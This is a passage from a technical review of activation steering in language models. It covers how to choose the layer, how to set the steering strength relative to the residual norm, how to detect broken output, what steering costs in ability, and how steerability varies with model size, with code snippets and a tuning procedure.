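A_lin measured on Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted the effect of steering on Qwen2.5-7B with a correlation of 0.88 and on Llama-3.1-8B with 0.85, nearly as well as those models' own profiles did. Measurements on a small model can therefore help you choose which concepts to try on a larger one, but not which layer to steer.

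#### Which layer to use

On Gemma-2-2B, Billa also steered every layer for the five original tasks. A_lin picked the best layer, or one at least 99% as good, for four of them. For geography it picked the last layer, where steering had almost no effect. Leaving out the last layer fixed this. The logit lens is often inaccurate at that layer, so excluding it from the start is sensible.

A_lin and the steering effect both rise with depth, which inflates their correlation across layers. Controlling for depth lowered the correlation to 0.51 over all five tasks. As in Braun's tests, a trained classifier was much less useful for choosing a layer. It was over 93% accurate at every layer, and for sequences, steering at the layer chosen with it raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer.

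Billa compared the middle-layer rule directly with later layers, using a vector that changes London to Paris. The vector was built from 20 prompts for each city. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0. The vector left its completions unchanged at layer 13, but at layer 22 the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, the vector had no effect at layer 8 but switched the completions to Paris at layer 13, the same layer number that had no effect in Gemma.

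The following code computes A_lin with the Transformers library for most Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. Each entry of `examples` contains a prompt and the ID of the correct next token.

```python
import torch

hits = torch.zeros(model.config.num_hidden_layers)
for prompt, answer in examples:
    ids = tok(prompt, return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
    with torch.no_grad():
        states = model(**ids, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
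        for layer, h in enumerate(states[1:-1]):
            scores = model.lm_head(model.model.norm(h[0, -1]))
            hits[layer] += scores.argmax().item() == answer
print(hits / len(examples))
```

The slice skips the input embeddings and the last layer. Billa suggests steering a concept if its peak is above 0.1 and not steering it if the peak is below 0.05.

Billa estimates the extra computation at about 10% of a forward pass. On a small model with a large vocabulary, the share can be much larger. Gemma-2-2B's output matrix has about 590 million entries, and applying it at 26 layers takes roughly as much computation as running the model on a six- or seven-token prompt. That is still far less computation than a search, which needs a steered pass for every layer.

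Billa also tried the logit lens on two models without attention, Mamba-1.4B (48 layers) and RWKV-1.6B (24 layers). Again, A_lin stayed at zero for the first 70 to 80% of the layers and then rose sharply. It peaked at layers 35 to 46 in Mamba and at layer 21 or 22 in RWKV. Neither model could do the arithmetic task, and A_lin was zero at every layer on that task. Billa did not steer either model, so these results suggest which layers to try in a hybrid such as LFM2 but don't show that steering works there.

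### Whether the target matters more than the size

Billa's main tests all score a single next token. A cheerful tone has no correct next token, so A_lin as defined can't locate it, and other studies find much earlier layers for such targets.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) searches every layer of 14 models for the best one at which to steer them to use analogies, a matter of style. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tests every second layer of three models. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers steering on questions about what idioms mean. The table combines the best layers from these three papers with those from Billa and *How Far Can You Steer?*.

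| Target | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single factual words | 22–24 | 25–31 | 25–26 |
| Seven behaviours | | 12–16 | 17–19 |
| Belief dynamics data sets | | 12 | 14 |
| Use of analogies | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| Idioms | | 3–4 | |

In the first row, the figures for Llama and Qwen are the layers where A_lin peaked, and those for Gemma are the layers that steered best. The best layer for single factual words and the best layer for the use of analogies are at least a quarter of the model's depth apart in all three models, and half or more in Gemma.

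Size makes much less difference in Gemma 2. In the analogy experiments, the best relative depth for its chat versions was 0.35 at 2 billion parameters, 0.43 at 9 billion and 0.35 at 27 billion. But for Qwen2.5, the best depth fell from 0.64 at 7 billion to 0.50 at 14 billion and 0.39 at 32 billion, a shift about as large as the one from changing the target. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives 0.29 to 0.40 for Llama-3.3-70B, close to the depths for the 8-billion model above.

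The comparison has weaknesses. Billa tested the base version of Gemma-2-2B, whereas layer 9 comes from the chat version. In the base version, the best layer for analogies was layer 2, but steering hardly worked there, scoring only 1.38 against 3.52 for the chat version. The studies also used different steering strengths, which can change how much the choice of layer appears to matter. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), where steering switches a model from one software tool to another, stronger steering narrowed the gap between the best layer and the last.

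Two 1-billion-parameter models with 16 layers each allow a closer comparison. The London-to-Paris vector did nothing at layer 8 of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa subtracted a refusal vector and found strong effects from layer 8 onwards, but almost none in the first few layers. The two experiments differ in more than the target, but the models are the same size and depth, so size can't explain the different results at layer 8.

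A likely explanation is that a vector added at a late layer acts almost directly on the word scores. That is enough to make "Paris" more probable, and one of Gemma's steered completions, "Paris, the capital of France is Paris", reads as if the word had become more likely everywhere. A manner of writing has to affect many different words depending on the context, which requires more computation in later layers.

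Late layers can also make a behaviour look more steerable than it is. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) relabelled the answers to multiple-choice questions after building the vector. At half depth, steering followed the meaning of the answer more than its position in the original list. At 75% and 87.5% depth, it followed the position more in all four models. A search that scores only answer letters could therefore select a layer where the vector steers towards a position in the list and has little effect on free-form text.

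Sentiment seems to fit the pattern for manner, though the evidence comes from an unusual model. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares four groups of three layers in MDLM, a 12-layer model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Steering layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points, and steering layers 9 to 11 changed it by 60. The paper gives no result for earlier groups, so the best layers could come before the middle. Idioms are harder to explain because their best layers come very early, but the choice of layer mattered less for them. The worst layer in each search lowered accuracy by 0.88 points on average.

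For a manner, d′, the separation measure from the previous section, can narrow the choice of layer. In the open-ended tests of *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), the layers with the highest d′ were at or near the best layer for most behaviours when activations were averaged over the whole response. When activations came from the last token alone, d′ was often misleading. For several behaviours on Qwen, it was highest at layers 24 to 30, but layers 14 to 18 steered best. A user can try the three layers with the highest d′ and read the results, though in a 16-layer model, trying every layer is hardly more work.

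### One layer, all layers or a different layer for each input

Steering every layer at once avoids having to choose one. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on OLMo-2-7B. They steered the model towards answers that were unfaithful to a source text, trained a detector on those answers, and tested it on real ones. The best detector scored 0.692 with one steered layer and 0.697 with all layers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is an indirect measure of steering on a single behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect much benefit from steering every layer, beyond not having to search for the best one.

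The best single-layer setting was a steering strength (α) of 9 at layer 6, and the best all-layer setting was 0.7 at each of the 32 layers, or about 22 in total. Both used vectors of length 1. Switching from one layer to all of them therefore requires a much smaller α at each layer.

A third option is to choose the layer separately for each prompt. The predictor described in *Where to Steer* (2026) does this, and improved average steerability over a fixed layer on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat and Qwen3-32B. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) extended the idea to several layers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. They used yes-or-no questions about six personality traits and measured the probability of the intended answer.

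On the Llama model, that probability averaged 78% without steering. Steering at one fixed layer per trait raised it to 81%, and steering at three fixed layers raised it to 86%. Steering at a single layer chosen for each question raised it to 87%, so choosing the layer for each question helped about as much as adding two fixed layers. Aya started at 87% and had less room to improve. On its questions with room to improve, steering at three fixed layers made the average worse for three of the six traits, while steering at three layers chosen for each question improved it for all six.

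The predictor is a lot of work for a home user, though. Training it requires steering each layer separately on many questions with known answers, and running it requires a second model to analyse each prompt. The experiments also used models with at least 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a 16-layer model would gain.

Steering at three layers chosen for each question raised Llama's average further, to 94%, but on Aya it gained only about one point over a single chosen layer. The effective layers formed a narrow band around the middle of the model, and their vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. Adding a second or third layer was therefore much like increasing α. Nelwan and Wicaksono searched all combinations of three layers for the best one. When the third layer came from this band, it added 8.0 points over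 two layers on Llama and 7.3 on Aya. But in a third of cases on Llama and 61% on Aya, the best combination included one of the model's first three layers, which added almost nothing.

But steering too many layers can ruin the text. With α = 1 at every steered layer, steering the Llama model on one trait (the desire to create allies) produced 30 severe breakdowns with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. When Nelwan and Wicaksono divided α by the square root of the number of layers, steering on the same trait produced at most 17 in total.

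## Setting the strength without breaking the output

Once the vector and layer are chosen, the remaining setting is the steering strength, α. If α is too small, the text barely changes, and if it is too large, the model repeats itself, never stops or produces nothing. In one experiment, the highest usable strength was 4 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 200 in a 9-billion-parameter one, so a strength copied from another model is unlikely to work.

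### Why the same strength is a different push

Bhandari and Wade scaled every steering vector to length 1, which makes α the length of the push. They measured the residual norm, the average length of the residual stream, at the middle layer they steered in each of four chat models. It was 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, 10.4 in Mistral-7B, 267.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and 403.3 in Gemma-2-9B. A push of length 4 is therefore 43% of the norm in Llama and 1% in Gemma.

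Models can differ this much because each layer rescales the stream before computing with it. If the stream and every update to it were twice as long, the model would write the same text, so nothing in training requires a particular length.

The rescaling is also the reason to measure a push as a share of the norm. If the push is at a right angle to h and c times as long, their sum is √(1 + c²) times as long as h, and rescaling shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + c²) of its size. With α = 4, the original content keeps 92% of its size in Llama and over 99.99% in Gemma. Reducing it to 92% in Gemma would take an α of about 172.

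The usual remedy is to set the share directly:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Wu and colleagues use this rule with the average norm at the steered layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own norm instead, and tries values of c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The two versions differ when some tokens have a much larger norm than others, as the first token of a text often does. Using its own norm would give that token a proportionally larger push.

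For a vector v at its raw length, c equals α‖v‖/‖h‖. In the Qwen3 models, the raw difference of means had a norm between 12% and 27% of ‖h‖, so reaching c = 0.2 would take an α of 1.7 at 12% and 0.7 at 27%.

The norm has to be measured because the model family doesn't predict it well. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested strengths up to 5,000 on a Gemma model and up to 500 on a Qwen model, a tenfold difference meant to allow for the Qwen model's smaller norm. The norms of Bhandari and Wade's Gemma and Qwen models differed by a factor of only 1.5. The norm also changes with depth, so moving the vector to another layer means measuring again.

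### Steering the length of an answer

Length is a convenient behaviour for finding out where steering breaks a model, because a program can measure it by counting tokens, while scoring most behaviours takes a classifier or a second language model. Bhandari and Wade built a vector for each model from pairs of wordy and terse answers to the same prompts. They then asked for step-by-step reasoning and steered the answers to be longer or shorter. They tested each strength on about ten prompts, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, and ran the whole experiment five times with fresh pairs and prompts.

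Bhandari and Wade counted an answer as a failure if it reached the limit without ending, got stuck in repetition or was empty. They reported the failure rate separately and took the median length of the remaining answers.

Answers grew longer gradually at first. Qwen's median length rose from 203 tokens without steering to 258 at α = 40. At higher strengths, the answers that still ended became much longer, with a median of 338 tokens for Llama at α = 12 in one 16-bit run. More and more answers hit the length limit, until all of them did.

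The terse direction shortened answers by only 12% to 30% at best, depending on the model. At higher strengths, the models ended their answers immediately and wrote nothing. This may be because the terse direction raises the probability of the end token, the special token a model produces to finish an answer. Once the end token becomes the most likely first token, the answer is empty.

The table shows each model's operating window, the range of strengths with almost no failures.

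| Model | Residual norm | Window for α | Window as a share of the norm | Best shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 10.4 | −4 to +4 | −0.38 to +0.38 | 27% at α = −4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to +8 | −0.64 to +0.85 | 30% at α = −6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | −40 to +40 | −0.15 to +0.15 | 15% at α = −25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | −200 to +200 | −0.50 to +0.50 | 12% at α = −160 |

Steering shortened Mistral's and Llama's output best at the very edge of the window. Compressing the models to 8 or 4 bits left these curves broadly the same.

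The failure rate also exposed a mistake in the original analysis plan. Bhandari and Wade had intended to compare models at the strength that produced half of the largest change in length. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma, the largest change was the drop to zero when every answer failed, so the rule selected strengths at which the output was close to breaking down.

They measured the loss of accuracy with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that the model solves in writing. Across runs at all three precisions, accuracy fell by an average of 53 percentage points where at least 30% of answers failed at a neighbouring strength, and by 8 points where fewer than 5% failed. Bhandari and Wade fixed the rule by discarding every strength with a failure rate above 10%. Anyone who tunes α by looking for the largest effect risks the same mistake.

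### What normalising fixes and what it leaves

The upper ends of the four windows differ by a factor of 50 in raw units, but by a factor of less than 6 as shares of the norm (0.15 to 0.85). Normalising therefore removes much of the difference between models and gives a sensible range to search, but a value that works for one model can still fail on another. For example, c = 0.4 is well inside the window for Llama and Gemma, slightly outside it for Mistral, and far outside it for Qwen, which began to fail at 0.22.

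Qwen's window may be narrow because a few large entries of the stream account for most of the norm. In some models, such entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If a single entry of 260 accounted for most of Qwen's norm of 267, the other entries would have a combined length of about 61, and a push of length 40 spread over them would be 66% of that length instead of 15% of the full norm. Bhandari and Wade mention such entries as a reason to study compression, but they did not test whether the entries explain the windows.

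The limit also depends on direction. In Llama, the same vector could be added at up to 0.85 of the norm but subtracted at only up to 0.64. All of these windows are for one behaviour, and a vector for cheerfulness or refusal could have a wider or narrower one. The four models are also close in size, so the windows can't show whether larger models tolerate more steering.

Wu and colleagues found a similar limit with single concepts such as Paris. As they raised the strength to eight times the norm, the effect peaked at a low or intermediate strength, then fell as the push degraded the model's predictions. The peak came at a different c in each model. They caution that pushes set to the same multiple of the norm may not affect the model equally.

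Normalising v also discards its length, which made α = 1 a natural unit for the raw difference of means. After division by ‖v‖, a behaviour that shifts the activations only slightly gets as large a push as one that shifts them a lot. Recording both α and c is useful because α gives the size of the push relative to the difference between the contrast pairs, and c gives its size relative to the stream.

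### Which tokens to steer

The effect of a given c also depends on which token positions the program steers. When generating text, a program normally keeps a record of the earlier tokens and runs the layers only for the newest one. Bhandari and Wade steered only the last position, first the final token of the prompt and then each new token, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Steering all positions alters the rest of the prompt too, so the model processes a distorted version of the question.

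Because of this difference, a benchmark can fail to detect the damage. Bhandari and Wade had planned to measure lost ability mainly with MMLU, a general knowledge test. A program scores each MMLU question in one forward pass by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters after the prompt. Last-position steering therefore changes only one token's stream per question, compared with about 300 in a 300-token answer.

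When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last position, accuracy on MMLU stayed flat over the full range of α. When they steered all positions, it fell from 0.80 to 0.36, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. With only the last position steered, the later layers could probably still read the intact question from the earlier tokens. The answers were also too short for errors to build up. Bhandari and Wade made GSM8K their main test instead, because the model has to write out its solution and is steered at every step.

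If damage builds up over many steered tokens, it makes sense to steer fewer of them. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compares steering every generated token with "prefix steering", which starts at the final prompt token and stops after a short span. Across four models and five tasks, short spans, sometimes of a single token, often kept much of the change in behaviour and preserved more of the models' general ability.

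A push that ends after one token can have a lasting effect because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, an attention layer computes a key, which determines how much attention the token receives, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Changing the token's stream changes both. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, the right push to one existing token gives an attention head exactly the same output as adding a word to the prompt. The proof covers one layer and assumes the rest of the context stays fixed, so it doesn't show that steering can replace prompting throughout a model. The first few steered words also remain in the text and influence what follows.

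Prefix steering could still control the format of the final answer after a stretch of unsteered reasoning. The best strength depends on how many tokens are steered. Strong steering at one position can approximate weaker steering over several, so an α tuned for steering every token may be too weak for steering only one.

### How much ability steering costs

Three studies from 2026 measured both how much steering changed a model's behaviour and how much ability the model lost. For sentiment, Bhandari and Wade usually chose the strength that gave half of the maximum effect. At that strength, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B lost between 2 and 5 points of GSM8K accuracy when run at 16 bits. But Bhandari and Wade chose a weaker effect whenever the loss reached 10 points, so these figures apply only to moderate steering.

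*How Far Can You Steer?* measures how far steering can shift a model's behaviour within a fixed limit on lost ability. It covers seven behaviours, each steered up and down, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, for a total of 56 combinations. The strength chosen for each combination was the one with the largest shift in the intended direction among those that stayed within the limit on MMLU, on science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on choosing plausible endings to a passage (HellaSwag). A strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was within the limit on all three tests. The final test applied the chosen strength, unchanged, to new questions.

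| Budget | Combinations with a usable strength | Kept the gain on new questions | Stayed within budget on new questions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | not given | not given | 43 (76.8%) |

Across the 109 distinct settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 points on the selection questions and 12.4 on the new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the increase wasn't a side effect of disturbing the model.

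The paper acknowledges that the low success rate at 1 point is partly due to statistical uncertainty. If steering flips 4% of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same. But the confidence interval for the change still extends about 1 point below zero, so the setting fails.

The settings with a 3-point budget then did worse on tests not used to choose them. GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.63%. The GSM8K figure is imprecise because each setting was tested on only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 settings individually showed a clear loss. Still, the average loss is about as large as the average gain in behaviour. The experiment started steering where the answer begins, so steering probably affected far fewer tokens in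 a multiple-choice answer than in a written solution. Bhandari and Wade found the same limitation in MMLU.

The rise in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of the push as a share of the norm, compared with 0.57 for the drop in GSM8K score. Perplexity is also quick to compute and needs no answer key, so it can serve as an early warning while tuning.

Settings that had passed the selection tests still caused other problems in free-form answers. A language model graded these answers from 0 to 4 without being told which were steered. The average sycophancy score moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. The average hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the steering was toward hallucination or away from it. Even with 4,096 tokens, Llama 3.1 left seven answers unfinished when steered away from refusal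 and five when steered toward hallucination.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They measured how clearly the answers expressed a given concept, along with eleven possible side effects, including changes in fluency, maths ability, social bias and unnecessary refusals. In both models, the side effects generally grew along with the intended effect as the strength increased.

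At the strength with the best overall score on Gemma-2-2B, the difference-of-means vector raised concept expression by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered relevance to the user's request by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26 on the same scale. This is a poor trade-off, though the choice of layer may be partly responsible. Yang and colleagues steered layer 20 in both models, which is halfway up the 9-billion-parameter model but more than three quarters of the way up the 2-billion-parameter one. Methods that train the vector by gradient descent generally did better.

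The same setting damaged the output more when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The gain in concept expression stayed at 0.31, but the losses grew to 0.61 for relevance and 0.58 for fluency. A strength tuned on English requests may be too high for requests in other languages.

On Gemma-2-2B, some steering vectors slightly raised accuracy on MMLU, an unrelated benchmark, when applied at low strength. Reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the improvement came from the particular direction and doesn't show that weak steering is always harmless.

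### A tuning procedure that counts failures

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests tuning in two steps, first finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, then looking below it for the strongest behaviour within a limit on lost quality. The following procedure does this with the failure rate as the first limit.

1. Run about 20 typical conversations through the unsteered model. At the chosen layer, record the length of the stream at every token except the first, and take the median as the norm.
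2. Collect 60 prompts like the ones you will use, in the same language. Keep 30 for tuning and set the other 30 aside.
3. With five of the tuning prompts, try c = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in the direction you want. Allow long answers, and stop at the first strength where some of them fail.
4. Try about six strengths up to that point on all 30 tuning prompts. Discard every strength with a failure rate above 10%.
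5. At the remaining strengths, score the behaviour and test the model on problems that it has to solve in writing. Steer exactly the same token positions as in normal use.
6. Choose the weakest setting that changes the behaviour enough, at least one step below the first strength you discarded. Then run it once on the prompts you set aside.

The following function checks one answer for the three kinds of failure. `tokens` contains the IDs of the newly generated tokens, including the end token, and `end_ids` contains the IDs that can end an answer.

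```python
def failed(tokens, end_ids, n=4):
    if len(tokens) < 5 or tokens[-1] not in end_ids:
        return True   # empty, or never finished
    runs = [tuple(tokens[i:i + n]) for i in range(len(tokens) - n + 1)]
    return len(set(runs)) < len(runs) / 2   # mostly repetition
```

Step 4 needs at least about 30 prompts. If none of the 30 answers fails, the true failure rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. With only ten answers and no failures, the rate could be as high as 26% at the same confidence level. Testing six strengths on 30 prompts, with 300 tokens per answer, generates 54,000 tokens, which takes half an hour at 30 tokens per second.

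The ability test needs more questions. Bhandari and Wade used 200 GSM8K problems at each strength. If steering changes the result on a tenth of them, the difference in accuracy is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way.

The behaviour score needs to be compared with scores from random vectors of the same length. *Playing Devil's Advocate* used ten random vectors at every strength and looked for the largest gap between the real vector's score and their average. Without this comparison, a broken model can look successfully steered in a two-choice test, because it picks the intended answer about half the time. If the unsteered model was sycophantic on 70% of questions, a collapse to 50% looks like a reduction in sycophancy.

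The starting values in step 3 come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the window may be different for smaller models. If no strength inside the window changes the behaviour enough, raising α above it will only produce failures. Better contrast pairs, a different layer, or stronger steering over fewer tokens are more likely to help.

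## Whether smaller models are easier or harder to steer

The starting values in the tuning procedure may or may not suit a smaller model, depending on how steering changes with size. Five studies compare models of different sizes, with conflicting results.

| Study | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* | Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion | Change in the probability of refusing | Shrinks with size |
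| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo-2 at 7 and 32 billion | Combined score for behaviour, coherence and diversity | 7 billion better in 8 of 16 comparisons, worse in 2 |
| Billa | Pythia from 160 million to 6.9 billion (three below 2 billion) | Concepts that the logit lens can find | Grows from 5 to 9 of 23 |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion | Range of useful strengths, coherence | 70 billion tolerates stronger steering |
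| Wu and colleagues | 17 models from 0.6 to 72 billion (three below 2 billion) | Change in the log-probability of a concept's words | No detectable trend in Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A small model could be hard to steer because it doesn't represent the concept, because the steering vector barely changes its output, or because the vector ruins the text before it changes the behaviour. Each of these problems can vary with model size independently of the others.

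### Whether the model represents the concept

The five Pythia models differ almost only in size, because EleutherAI, a research group, trained them all on the same data in the same order. Billa used 23 of the two-answer concept families, such as Europe or Asia, and counted a family as steerable if A_lin, the accuracy of the logit lens, rose above 0.1 at any layer. The first three columns of the table show models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

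| | 160 million | 410 million | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families counted as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean peak A_lin | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Mean rise in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The number of steerable families levels off at 2.8 billion parameters, but "steerable" here is based on logit lens results, not on steering the model. The last row shows the results of actual steering, where the effect is largest at 410 million parameters. Billa notes that the effect grew about 3.4 times between the smallest and largest models, but all of that growth came between the two smallest.

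A_lin partly measures a model's knowledge. In Gemma-2-2B, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.95 across tasks on prompts that the model answered correctly, and never exceeded 0.17 on prompts that it answered incorrectly. A small model answers fewer factual prompts correctly, so it will have fewer factual words with a high A_lin. On geography, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.28, compared with 0.54 to 0.68 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gap was much smaller on sequences such as the days of the week, where Gemma-2-2B scored 0.71 and the larger models scored 0.74 to 0.82. These models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the gaps.

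Small models can contain a lot of information that the logit lens misses. Wu and colleagues recorded the activations of 17 models at the names of 45 cities and trained a linear regression to predict each city's latitude and longitude. On cities left out of the training, the regression explained 43% to 68% of the variance in every model. For Qwen3-0.6B, it explained 53% of the variance in latitude and 67% in longitude, almost the same as the 56% and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. With shuffled coordinates, it explained almost none.

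A model with 0.6 billion parameters can represent the locations of cities about as clearly as one with 70 billion. But even when a location can be read from the activations, adding a vector may not change what the model writes about it. Both experiments also deal with facts and single words. For attitudes and dispositions, the nearest evidence is Tan and colleagues' finding that question sets kept roughly the same order of difficulty from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.1 70B.

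### How far a push moves the output

#### A curve through three points

The clearest claim that small models respond more comes from *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. The experimenters steered the three Llama 2 chat models on multiple-choice questions about harmful requests. They tried every layer of each model and fitted a curve to the three peak effects:

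$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

Here y is "peak effectiveness" and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion.

The formula has three adjustable numbers: the level where the curve flattens out, its height above that level, and how fast it falls. It can therefore fit three points exactly if they fall and then flatten. A close fit is no evidence that the formula is right, and testing it would take at least a fourth model.

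Extended to small models, the curve gives 0.76 at 3 billion parameters and 1.66 at 1 billion. The paper plots its effects as changes in probability, which can't be greater than 1, but the curve passes 1 at about 2.3 billion parameters. If y were in percentage points, 1.66 would be possible, but then steering would have moved the 7-billion-parameter model by only a fifth of a percentage point.

Other formulas do no better. The power law y = a + bx^(−k) also has three adjustable numbers, and fitting it to the exponential's values at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters gives a value of several hundred at 1 billion. The measurements don't constrain the value below 7 billion.

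The remaining evidence is that one 7-billion-parameter model responded more strongly than its two larger relatives on one behaviour. The paper suggests that the additional computation in larger models weakens the vector's effect, but it doesn't test this. The experimenters scaled each vector to the average length of the difference vectors in their data set, not to a share of the residual norm. The vector's size relative to the residual norm may therefore have differed between models, which would change the effect even if the models were equally responsive.

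#### Why the measure matters

Changes in probability are also hard to compare between models that gave the intended answer different probabilities before steering. Suppose there are two possible answers, and steering raises the logit of the intended one by 2 relative to the other in three models. A model that started at 50% rises to 88%, a gain of 38 points. One that started at 95% gains only 4 points, and one that started at 1% gains 6.

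A larger model that already behaves as intended can look hard to steer because it has little room to improve. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that in their own multiple-choice tests, a model that is honest 95% of the time can become at most 5 percentage points more honest. A small model can also look hard to steer if it gives the right word almost no probability, while a larger model that starts with a higher probability looks easier. Steering can therefore seem to get easier or harder with size, depending on the starting points, even when the logits change by the same amount.

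#### How an apparent trend arises

Wu and colleagues studied how much of an apparent size effect comes from choices like these. They built a vector for each concept, such as Paris, by averaging the activations on three to eight sentences about it and subtracting the average on ten neutral sentences. They then added each vector while the model processed neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is".

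The first experiments applied the raw vector at a fixed strength and layer, and measured the probability of the first target token. The effect increased with each larger model from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B. These results alone could suggest that steerability emerges as models grow.

The recipe has three weaknesses, and Wu and colleagues found that correcting any one of them removed the significant trend:

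- **Raw units.** They replaced the raw strength with a fixed share of the residual norm, the rule given in the section on strength.
- **The measure.** They scored complete words and subtracted the score of a paired concept, such as Tokyo for Paris. A push that makes every city more likely then no longer counts as steering towards Paris.
- **Fixed settings.** They divided 24 concepts into four groups, chose the layer and strength that worked best on three groups, and measured the effect on the fourth. They repeated this so that every group served once as the test.

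Tuning the layer and strength of steering also avoids making larger models look much harder to steer than they are. Wu and colleagues counted a concept as passing if its vector raised the right words, the paired concept's vector had the reverse effect, and random vectors had neither effect. They first steered at a fixed layer two thirds of the way up the model, with a vector scaled to the residual norm. The share of concepts that passed was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% across five Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest. When the settings were chosen on other concepts, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

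#### No detectable trend is not the same as no trend

The table gives the average effect in all 17 models, measured as the rise in the log-probability of the concept's words relative to the paired concept's words. The numbers in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Family | Under 2 billion | 3 to 4 billion | 8 to 9 billion | 14 billion | 24 billion and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
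| Qwen | 9.4 (0.6), 17.2 (1.7) | 6.9 (4) | 13.2 (8) | 13.1 | 4.9 (32), 7.1 (72) |
| Llama | 11.0 (1) | 13.1 (3) | 11.0 (8) | | 4.5 (70) |
| Phi | | 29.4 (3.8) | | 17.8 | |
| Mistral | | | 7.0 (8) | | 5.5 (24) |
| Gemma | | | 21.0 (9) | | 22.9 (27) |

The low values in the last column don't show that large models are harder to steer. Wu and colleagues may have missed better settings for those models, because they tried only two layers and three strengths, compared with three layers and five strengths for the Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also ran the large models at 4-bit or 8-bit precision, although an 8-bit control at 32 billion parameters suggests that this mattered little.

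For the five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the fitted slope is +0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with either no trend or a moderate rise. The models span about 4.5 doublings, so a slope of 0.73 would add about 3.3 to an average effect of about 12. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

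The true uncertainty is probably larger than this interval. Wu and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly drawing concepts at random from the 24 and refitting the slope, with the same five models each time. The interval therefore reflects how much the slope depends on the choice of concepts, but not how much it would vary between training runs. Each Qwen3 model comes from its own training run, and another run at the same size could give a different effect. The drop from 17.2 at 1.7 billion parameters to 6.9 at 4 billion is far larger than any change a slope of 0.31 would produce.

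Fitting a line to the five averages in the table, with each model as one data point, gives nearly the same slope (about +0.30) but a 95% interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. The interval is so wide that steering could become much easier or much harder as models get larger.

Wu and colleagues got a similarly wide interval, from −2.87 to +4.05, when they repeated the analysis with three test prompts per concept instead of six. They attribute the extra width to using fewer prompts. But halving the prompts should widen an interval by a factor of at most about 1.4, and this one is eight times as wide as the six-prompt interval, so the six-prompt result should be read with some caution.

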